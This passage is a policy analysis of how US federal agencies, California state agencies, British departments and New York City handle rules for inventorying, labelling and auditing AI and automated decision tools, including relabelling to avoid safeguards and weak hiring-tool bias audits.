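A companion memo, M-25-22, covers buying AI, but agencies still have to decide when in a purchase to assess the risks. Langevin noted that agencies and vendors find it hard to tell when to do the assessments, because the AI guidance is added to the ordinary purchasing rules. M-25-21 requires only that testing and the impact assessment come before deployment, so an agency can sign a contract, pay for integration and train its staff before anyone tests the tool. By then a bad result is expensive to act on. An early assessment may become outdated, however, if the vendor changes the product before delivery. The timing matters because many of the tools agencies use involve contractors. *Assessing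 the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank Brookings, found that contractors were involved in 72 percent of the deployed uses whose origins agencies disclosed.

### Ways out of the safeguards

Most disputes about the rule concern the phrase "a principal basis". The word "a" suggests that a decision can have several principal bases, so a tool need not be the only or even the main one. The memo also states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency cannot exempt a tool merely because a person signs the decision.

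M-25-21 has a weaker list of presumed high-impact uses than M-24-10 had. Both memos use "principal basis" in their definitions, but M-24-10's list included AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. The list in M-25-21 covers only AI that already serves as a principal basis. An agency can therefore argue that the presumption never covered a tool in a listed field, such as hiring, in which case it owes no written explanation. OPM's August 2026 hiring memo, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, notes in a footnote that the presumption does not cover every hiring use.

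An agency might receive 100 scholarship applications and use an AI tool to score them. If an official reads all 100 and decides, using the scores as a second opinion, the agency can reasonably say that the official's review is the basis for each decision. If the official reads only the 20 with the highest scores, the tool has in effect rejected the other 80. OPM's argument that independent review supplies the justification would cover only the 20 that the official read. Whether a tool is high-impact therefore depends on how the office uses it, and inventory entries seldom include that information.

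Agencies that want to use a listed tool without all the safeguards can take one of three formal routes:

| Route | Who decides | Condition | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding that a presumed use is not high-impact | An "appropriate" official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer | The use does not meet the definition | Public summary; OMB gets the finding if it asks |
| Pilot | The Chief AI Officer certifies it | Limited scale and duration, with opt-in where possible and safeguards where practicable | The agency tracks the certification centrally |
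| Waiver | The Chief AI Officer, who may not delegate the decision | The safeguard would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | Report to OMB within 30 days; public summary; yearly renewal |

A waiver is the only route in which the agency admits that the tool is high-impact and will lack a safeguard. It is also the only one that automatically triggers a report to OMB.

### The early record

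Agencies had a poor record of carrying out AI rules well before the debate over "a principal basis". Lawrence and colleagues identified 45 requirements in Executive Order 13960, an earlier order on AI leadership and the AI in Government Act of 2020. In October and November 2022 they searched public sources for evidence that agencies had carried out each one, and could verify fewer than 40 percent. They also looked for AI inventories at up to 220 agencies and found that nearly half had published none, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. About 88 percent of the agencies that probably had to publish a plan for regulating AI had not done so.

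Agencies may have done some of the missing work without publishing it, but this cannot explain the missing inventories and plans, which they were required to publish. Lawrence and colleagues blamed the shortage of skills and staff, a lack of committed leadership, and orders that left unclear which agencies had to comply, what counted as AI and what an agency's silence meant.

GAO found similar disorder in the fiscal 2022 inventories. Fifteen of 20 agencies had incomplete or inaccurate data, and two had listed systems that they later decided were not AI. An agency gains nothing by reporting a system it does not have to report, so those two errors suggest confusion rather than concealment.

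In January 2025, Ho and new co-authors published a follow-up with the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. For *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), they searched public records at 266 agencies up to October 2024 and interviewed Chief AI Officers. They found that 30 of 35 large agencies (86 percent) had published the compliance plans that M-24-10 required. Only five of 40 agencies (12 percent) had published comparable plans under the earlier leadership order. The groups differ, and the later one contains only large agencies, but the improvement is too big for that to explain all of it.

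White House attention, deadlines and a template for agencies are a likelier cause of the improvement than money. Sixty-five percent of agencies had not specifically asked Congress for AI funds for fiscal 2025, and those that had, excluding the Defense Department, requested an average of $270,000 for the Chief AI Officer's work. Eighty-nine percent of the publicly named officers already held another post. The plans were also easy to produce, and the harder parts were often missing. Of 42 agencies that filed plans, 25 reported writing guidance on generative AI, 14 mentioned safeguards for it and nine explained how the safeguards worked.

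### What the 2025 inventory counted

OMB's combined inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 AI uses, of which 445 are high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large hospital system, reported 215 of the 445. Government Executive calculated growth of 105 percent from a 2024 count of 1,757. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives growth of nearly 70 percent, which implies about 2,130 uses in 2024 and is the better figure.

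Some of that growth comes from broader reporting. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's strategy and use had not changed much. NASA had begun to list research and development projects it had previously left out. OMB's 2025 instructions exempt basic and applied research, but not research meant to produce a tool for the agency's own use or research with an approved path into operations. OMB also told agencies to "err on the side of inclusion" when unsure. Without NASA in either year's count, growth falls to about 50 percent.

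High-impact uses made up about 12 percent of the 2025 inventory, whereas rights- and safety-impacting uses made up about 16 percent a year earlier. (The federal CIO Council's *AI in Action* gives 13 percent for 2024, probably from the smaller early count.) NASA lowers the 2025 share because only one of its 425 entries is high-impact. Without NASA, the share would be about 14 percent, which makes the fall weaker evidence that agencies relabelled tools wholesale to escape the safeguards.

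To check for relabelling, Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. Of those with a risk label in 2024, 175 (85 percent) kept one and 32 lost it. If those 32 had kept their labels, the labelled share excluding NASA would be about 15 percent. Known relabelling accounts for about one point of the four-point fall, and NASA for a little more. The number of labelled uses still rose, from 351 to 445.

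The 32 are a minimum, because matching by name misses any tool that an agency renamed. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) provides a likely example. In 2024 its refugee office listed a tool called "Triaging Notice of Concern Submissions", which sorted reports about the safety of children released from the office's care and recommended which to handle first. The 2025 inventory lists a very similar tool called "Structuring Notice of Concern Data", with no mention of priorities and no high-impact label, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* The inventory doesn't show whether the office dropped the ranking function, which would make the tool less risky and justify reconsidering the label, or changed only the description, which would be reclassification.

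HHS labelled just two of nearly 450 uses high-impact, and none of the four uses it had flagged in 2024 kept a risk label. HHS did not even presume that a planned tool to do "the first cut at scoring" scholarship essays was high-impact, although the tool closely resembles the hypothetical case of the 100 applications. The safeguards did not yet apply because the tool was still in development, but the label would have let the office know that they soon would.

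Across the government, agencies put 110 uses in a new category, presumed high-impact but determined not to be. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs immigration enforcement and airport security, made the most visible use of it. In January 2026 DHS listed 51 active uses as high-impact and put 46 in the new category, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One of the 46 is ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir that helps immigration officers find people for enforcement. DHS said the tool's outputs are only "normalized address data" and not a principal basis for action. This argument is weak if officers go to the address the tool gives them, because a wrong address would affect whoever lives there.

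### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had a lot left to do when the deadline arrived. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information on safeguards. FedScoop then asked 28 agencies what they had done by 3 April and compared their answers with their updated inventories.

The VA had the most work to do and apparently did it. It filled in all nine fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them, so the rule no longer applied to them. Most of the rest of its 215 high-impact uses were not yet in operation. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, found less detail in the VA's 2025 inventory than in the previous one, so complete answers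 may not mean that the VA took much more care.

Some agencies with much less to document did worse. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the monitoring plan as unfinished and the independent review as not done. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had one deployed high-impact use, which did not yet meet all the requirements. The State Department retired one high-impact tool and kept two others whose inventory entries listed no appeal process. The Labor Department reported full compliance for a single tool, which removes personal information from documents. The General Services Administration published an inventory with no risk categories.

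Two agencies took tools out of the high-impact category. The Department of Energy removed the two Copilot tools, and the EPA removed an AI records management system. The Energy Department also had the only waiver in use that FedScoop described. It exempts a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned from the independent review. The department lists this tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver. Perhaps the laboratory got the waiver before somebody reconsidered the label, or was being careful.

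Transportation, Commerce, HHS, Justice and DHS had posted no update and did not answer FedScoop's questions. DHS had a partial excuse, because a funding lapse had restricted its work for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings did not accept that excuse, since the department had known about the deadline for a year.

DHS updated its AI inventory in July 2026, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the new version with January's. The department had filled in most of the missing safeguard information and retired four uses, including a tool for screening job applicants' résumés and the "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated how likely noncitizens were to abscond while their cases were pending. DHS gave no reasons for the retirements, so the rule may have prompted them or the tools may have been of little use.

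Other changes reduced the number of tools under the safeguards. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) relabelled a mobile identity tool for travellers as not high-impact, gave no reason, and erased the safeguard information it had entered. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot", although DHS had reported it as operational since September 2025. ICE also deleted the tool's safeguard fields, all of which had been marked "in-progress". But DHS did relabel one tool as high-impact, an airport security system called Answer Engine.

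In September the SBA's fraud-detection pilot raised the same problem. The agency had reported no high-impact uses. It signed a $300,000 pilot contract with Palantir in January and announced in July that it was expanding its anti-fraud work with the company. The exemption for pilots might have covered the project, but only if the Chief AI Officer had certified it and the agency had tracked the certification centrally. Managers argued instead that the use was not high-impact. FedScoop reported that the SBA has since accepted all six of its inspector general's recommendations, including a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

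### Self-interest, capacity, orders or wording

Critics think some agencies read the rule to suit themselves. Quinn Anex-Ries, the policy analyst who criticised OPM's hiring memo, asked whether HHS had made a "faithful reading of the definition or an opportunistic reading". He noted that the department's explanations were two sentences long. Friedler thought the "principal basis" wording confused some officials and gave others a loophole. She would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is easier to answer. Her test would cover more of the dangerous tools, but it might also cover a program that only sorts a caseworker's files, and agencies could then spend their testing effort on trivial systems.

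The agencies mostly described what their tools do. HHS said its refugee tools extracted data and checked whether forms were complete. DHS described most of its exempted tools as support for human decisions. NASA said it had thoroughly assessed three possible high-impact uses and found that they did not meet the criteria. The EPA described its review of existing uses as routine verification. The Energy Department did not explain the Copilot change. OPM justified its push for AI in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, a blog post on its memo, by noting that hiring takes an average of 87 days.

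A shortage of staff and skills explains the early record and much of the lateness. Brookings counted 318 federal job listings in 2024 that asked for AI skills, and only 160 for full-time AI roles from the start of 2025 to its report in April 2026. Many of the specialists hired in the 2024 recruitment drive were easy to dismiss when the cuts of 2025 began because they were still on probation. The shortage explains the differences between agencies less well. The VA documented 90 tools, while NASA and the EPA each failed to finish one. Hospitals routinely check medical devices before using them, so the VA may have had staff who were used to this work, in which case both skill and mission played a part.

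Relabelling a tool takes less work than assessing it, so relabelling could reflect either a shortage of staff or self-interest. The choice of which tools to relabel is better evidence. An agency short of staff would probably drop the label from marginal tools first and give up the ones it values least, whereas a self-interested agency would protect the tools its mission depends on. Copilot and a records system look marginal, but a licence plate reader for ICE and identity checks for CBP are close to those agencies' main work. Nine of the 32 downgrades that Brookings found were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including one that helps FBI field offices sort threats.

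CBP's deletion of finished safeguard entries may not show bad faith. OMB's form asks for those fields only when a deployed tool is high-impact, so an official who changed the label may have cleared them as a matter of course. The missing reason is stronger evidence, because the memo requires a public explanation when an agency decides that a presumed use is not high-impact, and writing one takes a few minutes. ICE's change to the licence plate reader is the most likely case of self-interest, because a tool that had been operational for months is hard to describe as a pilot of limited scale and duration. There could still be an innocent explanation, such as a real reduction in its use.

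ICE and CBP, both part of DHS, kept the high-impact label on Mobile Fortify, a valued app that identifies people in the field from their faces and fingerprints. When DHS listed the app in January, ICE had not finished its impact assessment and had no appeal process, although agents had used the app since May 2025. Journalists and members of Congress were already watching it closely. This fits Carpenter's reputation theory, which predicts that an agency will label a tool honestly when outsiders can see it, but one tool is too few to establish the pattern.

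Orders from above explain the general push to adopt AI better than they explain how agencies labelled particular systems. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, argue that the Trump administration values Chief AI Officers for getting systems into operation, whereas the Biden administration valued them for building oversight. They infer this from official documents and the careers of 26 members of the officers' council, so the evidence is suggestive at best. If they are right, an agency that missed the deadline may have had little to fear from the White House. But a general push for adoption should have affected all agencies similarly, and in 2025 the high-impact share was 59 percent at the VA, 36 percent at Justice, 23 percent at DHS and under 1 percent at HHS. OPM's memo cannot have caused the spring relabelling either, because it came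 out in August.

Unclear wording is the explanation with the best direct evidence, which comes from inside DHS. Brookings found that in the 2025 inventory, ICE classed a use as not high-impact whenever the output was not the principal basis for a decision, while CBP labelled such uses high-impact and noted that the output was not the "sole basis". The two agencies do related work under the same department head and the same memo, and self-interest alone would have pushed both towards the laxer reading. Of the uses that Brookings matched across the government, eight gained a risk label and 32 lost one. The imbalance could mean that ambiguity mostly helped agencies that wanted fewer duties, but one would also expect it from a narrower list of uses presumed to be high-impact, without any bad faith.

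The wording probably accounts for most of the inconsistency, and self-interest for a smaller number of cases in which an agency used the ambiguity to protect a tool close to its mission. The evidence does not suggest that agencies are generally resisting the rule, since 85 percent of the labelled uses that Brookings could match kept their labels. In September 2025, OPM's *AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) listed the kinds of effect that would make one of the agency's own systems high-impact, but it did not mention the principal-basis test on which OPM's memo relies. The memo now makes it possible to compare these explanations in hiring. If departments that had treated hiring tools as high-impact drop the label in their next inventories but keep testing the tools, they were probably confused about the wording. If they drop both the label and the testing, they were either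 following OPM's lead or had already wanted to stop testing and used the memo to do so.

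## California's inventory of high-risk systems

California requires much less of its agencies than the federal government does. Assembly Bill 302, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2023, requires a yearly list of the high-risk automated systems that state agencies use, develop or plan to buy, but agencies don't have to test those systems or stop using them. In the first year, no agency listed any systems. The law requires so little that agencies should have complied easily unless they had a reason to keep a system off the list.

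### What the law covers

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 302* (2023) defines an automated decision system as a computational process, built on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI, that produces a "simplified output" such as a score or recommendation. That output must assist or replace human discretion and materially affect people. The system is high-risk if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, for example on housing, education, employment, credit, health care or criminal justice. The definition excludes spam filters, calculators and databases.

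The word "assist" makes California's definition broader than the federal "principal basis" test. It covers a system even if the official reads every file and uses the system's score only as a second opinion.

For each system, the inventory must describe the decisions it supports, the alternatives, any research on how well it works, the personal data it uses and any safeguards. An agency with no safeguards can comply by reporting none. The reporting duty ends on 1 January 2029. The Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *SB 719* (2026) describes a plan to extend it to 2032, but the law passed under that number in June concerns access to connected cars, according to CalMatters' *SB 719* (2026).

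The bill requires the California Department of Technology, which oversees the state's IT projects, to conduct a "comprehensive inventory". The department chose to survey agencies, although the bill does not require it to rely on their own reports. Its undated FAQ, *High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Data Collection*, advises agencies that need help interpreting the statute to ask their own lawyers. The department also asks for a separate form for each high-risk system, so truthfully answering "yes" takes more work than answering "no".

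Agencies had some guidance on which systems legislators considered high-risk. *AB 302* (2023), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, lists tools that determine eligibility for benefits or predict reoffending as likely examples. It also quotes the bill's author as saying that agencies were already using automated systems to detect unemployment fraud. The committee knew of no opposition, and the Assembly had passed the bill 79 to 0.

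### A count of zero

In 2024, the California Department of Technology asked 204 state bodies whether they had any high-risk automated decision systems, and gave them the legal definition on the form. All 198 that replied said no, according to the department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025). The bodies that said no included the corrections department and the Employment Development Department (EDD), which pays unemployment benefits.

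Both had well-known systems that seemed to qualify. The nonprofit news site CalMatters pointed out that the corrections department assigns recidivism scores to the vast majority of its prisoners. It also uses COMPAS, a commercial assessment tool that earlier reporting had described as racially biased. In December 2020, EDD used fraud scores from Thomson Reuters, an information company, and paused benefits for 1.1 million people over the Christmas holidays. About 600,000 of those claims later proved legitimate. (Some accounts give 600,000 as the number paused.)

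EDD refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used the tool, saying the information could help criminals. Yet an undated assessment by EDD describes Thomson Reuters as a tool it "currently uses", in place since December 2020. The state's technology chief, Jonathan Porat, said his department relied on agencies to report accurately, because even when an agency has a contract, "we don't know how or if they're using it".

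Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, who research surveillance and technology, requested the data behind the inventory's count of zero. They report in *Why California’s AI transparency law for state government use* (2026), a guest commentary in CalMatters, that they received one spreadsheet with "no" beside each agency and no sign of further inquiry. The 97 percent response rate therefore showed that agencies had returned the form, but it revealed very little about their systems.

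In 2024 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed that agencies assess the risks of algorithms that make consequential decisions about people. Three legislative staff analyses estimated that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, with ongoing costs in the billions. A person familiar with the analyses told CalMatters that the estimates and the empty inventory could not both be right.

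Many of the bodies in such estimates are exempt from AB 302, which explains part of the contradiction. *AB 1018* (2025), the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' report on Bauer-Kahan's next bill, includes possible costs of hundreds of millions of dollars a year each for local agencies and for the courts, neither of which has to report to the inventory. But it gives a similar figure for state agencies. The state's Health and Human Services Agency expected annual costs of up to the low tens of millions of dollars across its 12 departments, partly because it expected to use more such systems. The final inventories for both years list no systems from those departments.

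### Six systems in the second report

The second report came out in June 2026, about five months late. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* lists six systems in use:

| System | Agency | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections | Assesses prisoners' needs and recommends a rehabilitation plan |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections | Predicts whether someone will be arrested for a felony within three years of release to parole |
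| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections | Recommends responses to parole violations, and whether to end parole |
| Proctorio | California State University | Flags possible cheating in remote exams |
| Turnitin's AI writing detector | California State University | Estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a student's work |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | EDD | Sorts unemployment claims by risk of fraud |

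The inventory also includes a discontinued university experiment in screening job applicants and a tool in development that checks whether cannabis packaging appeals to children.

It is hard to see how the corrections department could have overlooked its systems a year earlier. State regulations require COMPAS and the Static Risk Assessment, and *California admits using high-risk AI*, a CalMatters story republished by KPBS, reports that the department has used COMPAS for at least a decade. The systems also plainly affect prisoners, since those with the highest Static Risk Assessment score cannot join the state's community re-entry programmes. The department cannot change an automated score, so a prisoner who disputes one has to appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record.

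The legal definition of a high-risk system did not change between the surveys, although the California Government Code's *Section 11546.45.5* (2024) gained a definition of "artificial intelligence" in January 2025. The number of bodies surveyed fell from 204 to 182, mainly because the California State University had 24 entries in the first survey and one in the second. This consolidation may explain the university's new answer, if the central office knew about tools that campuses had not thought to report, but it cannot explain the new answers from corrections or EDD.

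In 2025 the technology department changed its review by sending detailed survey instructions, interviewing agencies that declared a system and letting agencies declare one after the deadline. KPBS reports that the department credits this closer review for the longer list. The review can be only part of the explanation, because the department interviewed only agencies that had already declared a system. Agencies declared 15 systems in all, and six agencies withdrew seven of them after the review.

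Most of the withdrawals look right, including those of traffic research tools, cybersecurity software and a camera system with its automated features switched off. The Department of Rehabilitation gave a weaker reason for withdrawing "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling". It said the tool only compiles data, but the name suggests that it also does modelling. The technology department agreed with all seven withdrawals.

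One of the department's review questions could later be used to narrow the law. The department asked whether a system's output was simple and used for an immediate decision, or more complex and part of a "more comprehensive review process". The statute covers any system that assists a decision, so a later reviewer would be wrong to treat the second answer as an exemption. That did not happen in 2025. EDD described its fraud tool as one of many factors, but the tool stayed on the list.

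Nobody checked the answers of agencies that said they had no high-risk systems. Copeland and Glaberson name two systems that are still missing from the inventory. One is an assessment system that has led to cuts in home care for disabled people, and the other is a model that predicts risk among patients of Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The agencies may have decided that these tools do not meet the definition, but the inventory gives reasons for leaving a system out only if the agency first declared it. The technology department also did not explain why corrections and EDD had changed their answers.

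### A similar register in Britain

The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that public bodies use to describe their algorithmic tools for a public register, began in 2021 as a voluntary scheme. In February 2024 the government made it mandatory for central departments, through policy rather than statute. In November 2024 the Guardian reported that the register held nine records and that no Whitehall department had added one since the standard became mandatory.

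In December the government published new records, along with rules on scope and exemptions. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records by January 2025 but still considered progress slow. The mandate had little visible effect for about ten months, and then the number of records more than tripled within weeks of the press report. Officials must have been working on some of those records already, so the press report probably affected the timing more than the total.

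British departments that ignored the standard left a visible gap in the register, but a California agency that answered "no" appeared to have complied, which made omissions harder for outsiders to notice.

### Why agencies said no

Lack of capacity does not explain the first result well, because answering yes takes a few minutes and the corrections department's own rules name the tools. The bill appropriated no money, which may explain why the technology department did not audit 204 bodies, but not why it failed to question the two agencies whose tools fitted the examples in the bill's analysis.

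The wording is unclear in borderline cases, as the seven withdrawals show. But unlike the errors under the federal rule, California's in 2024 were all omissions, and no agency declared even a doubtful case. If the ten agencies that declared a system in the second round had similar systems in the first, and each independently had a 30 percent chance of declaring one, the chance that none would do so is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. However, they probably did not decide independently. A shared legal reading, or a shared belief that the form was a formality, would make it much more likely that none declared a system.

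The agencies' unanimity is more likely to come from the technology department's habits than from an order from above. There is no evidence of such an order, and Newsom was governor throughout. The department describes California as having a "federated governance model", in which each agency makes its own determinations, and its first report calls agencies "customers". Because the department depends on the cooperation of the agencies it surveys, it has a reason not to challenge their answers.

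The self-interest explanation fits the corrections department and EDD best. Both had tools that were close to their main work and had already drawn criticism, and neither had much to gain from calling them high-risk. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for EDD than it first seems, because the second inventory describes the fraud tool without revealing the tool's rules.

Declaring a system placed almost no direct burden on an agency, unlike the federal high-impact label, which brings safeguards that an agency can escape by relabelling a tool. The indirect burden could be large. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1248* (2026) explains that the inventory was meant to provide transparency before legislators regulated these systems further. An agency that declares a system therefore helps make the case for rules that it will have to pay to follow. It will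 also find it hard to claim later that the same tool falls outside a similar definition.

Suppose that the form costs an agency $5,000 in staff time, and that a later law, with a 30 percent chance of passing, would cost it $1 million for the system. By declaring the system, the agency gives up a 40 percent chance of later arguing successfully that the law doesn't apply. The expected cost of declaring is therefore $5,000 plus 0.3 × 0.4 × $1 million, or $125,000. If the agency would pay $500,000 to avoid the embarrassment of being caught, it does better to stay silent as long as the chance of exposure is below 25 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how filling in a form honestly can be expensive even when the form has no penalties attached.

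In 2025, the corrections department told legislative staff working on AB 1018 that it used no platforms it considered automated decision systems, so it expected no immediate costs from the bill. It said the cost could be significant if the bill applied to COMPAS, the Static Risk Assessment and similar tools. Because AB 1018 defined automated decision systems in line with existing law, the department's reading of the term affected both its budget and its response to the inventory.

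This shows that the corrections department connected the definition with the cost, but not that cost caused its first "no". The Department of Finance had the same incentive, yet it told the same staff that AB 1018 might apply to its AI pilot for analysing bills, and it declared the pilot to the inventory before withdrawing it. Cost also doesn't explain why corrections changed its answer, because AB 1018 was still pending in April 2026. A greater risk of exposure is a better explanation. By then CalMatters had publicised the missing tools, and corrections had itself named them to legislative staff as possible automated decision systems. But publicity did not work quickly, since corrections was still denying that it used such systems months after the CalMatters story.

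The cost explanation could be tested better if California attached duties to the systems on its list. SB 1248 would have barred agencies from denying someone a benefit or licence solely because of an automated output, but it failed in the appropriations process in May 2026, shortly before the second report came out. If a similar bill passes and agencies then remove systems from the list while still using them in the same way, cost will be the most likely reason.

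## New York City's audit law for hiring software

Under the federal and California rules, agencies are supposed to police their own software, whereas New York City's Local Law 144 puts an agency in charge of policing the software that employers use to score, rank and reject job applicants. That agency, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, also licenses businesses and enforces consumer and workplace laws. It read its mandate narrowly and then did little to enforce the law, though an agency might be expected to prefer a broad reading that gave it authority over more firms.

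### A yearly audit with no pass mark

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) lets an employer or employment agency use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer or agency has posted a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer or agency must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

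The audit's main product is the impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives an example in which a tool advances 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7 percent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6 percent). White applicants have the highest rate, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 ÷ 51.7, or 0.84. Under the four-fifths rule, a convention in federal employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. If the tool had advanced nine fewer Black applicants, the ratio would have fallen just below 0.8.

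Local Law 144 does not require an employer to act on the results of an audit, so the employer can keep using a tool with poor ratios unless another law against discrimination prevents it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection confirmed this in its list of frequently asked questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The law relies on publicity instead. Applicants can avoid an employer whose tool has poor ratios, and an employer embarrassed by its ratios can buy a better tool.

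A good impact ratio can also hide bias. When a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, but the 20 highest scores all belong to men. The impact ratio is 1.00, yet an employer who interviews only the top 20 will interview no women.

Pooling can have the same effect, because the department lets auditors combine data from different types of job. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants for office jobs, and the reverse for warehouse jobs. The pooled ratio is 1.00, but the ratio within each type of job is 0.67. A Stanford study found that tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role (reported in Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*).

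### From statute to rule

The Council left most of the law's terms for the department to define. The department published drafts of its rule in September and December 2022 and a final version in April 2023. It postponed enforcement twice, the second time to 5 July 2023, six months after the law took effect.

| Question | Statute | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| How much must the tool influence the decision? | It must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion | It must be the only factor, outweigh every other criterion, or overrule other conclusions |
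| Whom does the tool screen? | "Candidates for employment", undefined | People who have applied for a specific position |
| Can applicants avoid the tool? | The notice must let them request an alternative process | They can ask, but this law does not oblige the employer to agree |
| Who may audit? | An "independent auditor", undefined | Nobody who works for, or has a financial stake in, the employer or vendor |
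| What must the audit measure? | Disparate impact by race, ethnicity and sex | Rates and ratios for each group, including combinations such as Asian women |

The rule is stricter than it had to be about auditors and calculations, and looser about which tools need an audit. Suppose an employer gives each finalist up to 40 points for a software score, 30 for an interview and 30 for a work sample. The software counts for more than any other criterion, so the law applies. If the employer changes the weights to 30, 35 and 35, it can use the same software without an audit or a notice. Changing the weights doesn't help an employer whose software rejects applicants before anybody looks at them, because the department counts screening as a decision, and the software is the only factor at that stage.

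The rule is narrower than the federal "principal basis" test and much narrower than California's "assist" standard.

The department's first draft already contained the three tests, so the formal comments do not show who first wanted them. *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023) includes a letter from ADP, a payroll and personnel company, which was glad that the tests would keep "supplemental uses of machine learning" outside the law. The US Chamber of Commerce asked the department to go further by removing the second and third tests, so that the law would cover only tools that an employer relies on exclusively, and by exempting automated résumé searches.

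Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, warned that the exceptions "threaten to swallow" the law, because employers would describe every use of software as one part of a holistic review. BABL AI, which sells audits of algorithms and so would gain from a broad rule, wrote that employers very rarely use a tool in a way that meets any of the three tests. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), the advocacy group that later criticised OPM's hiring memo, objected to the definition of a candidate. It pointed out that the statute limits the notice requirement, but not the audit requirement, to people who have applied, and that the rule would leave out tools that target job advertisements or search résumé databases. The department kept its definition.

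The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection narrowed the third test between the drafts. The first draft covered software that an employer used to "overrule or modify" other conclusions, and the department's *Proposed Rule Amendments* (2022) dropped "or modify". If a manager ranks an applicant third and the software's score moves the applicant to sixth, the software has modified the manager's conclusion but arguably not overruled it. The department said it changed the definition "to ensure greater focus".

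But employers did not get everything they asked for. ADP and the Chamber wanted companies to be allowed to use their own staff as auditors, as in the first draft, but the department refused. It also kept the second and third tests. The law firm Proskauer noted that the final rule widened the definition of AI by deleting a requirement about how developers refine their models. These choices probably fit an agency that wanted clear rules and a manageable number of cases better than one that was simply doing what business wanted, though the department's stated reasons are too brief to prove that.

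### The first count

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, chosen at random from a list made up mostly of firms that had hired Cornell graduates, and spent up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

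It is tempting to conclude that about 95 percent of employers broke the law, but the researchers did not. They coined the term "null compliance" for cases in which an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. They listed seven possible reasons for one:

- The employer uses no such tool.
- It uses one but has not heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool falls outside the law.
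- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit but chose not to publish it.
- It sends its notices by post or email, where the students could not see them.
- It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. According to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), other employers also avoided the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. Some audits may therefore be missing because the law led employers to avoid the tools, which is perhaps not the effect the Council wanted.

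The published audits look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. The researchers also knew of an employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and did not answer when they asked why.

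Part of the explanation is a rule that lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. About 20 percent of the ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups. In the department's own example, the only ratio below 0.8 when race and sex are combined is 0.79, for Native American women, 7 of whom advanced out of 17. They are under 1 percent of the 2,571 applicants, so an auditor could omit their ratio but would still have to report the counts. Omitting the ratio is statistically defensible, because it would have been 0.90 if one more woman had advanced, but it means the audit protects the smallest groups least.

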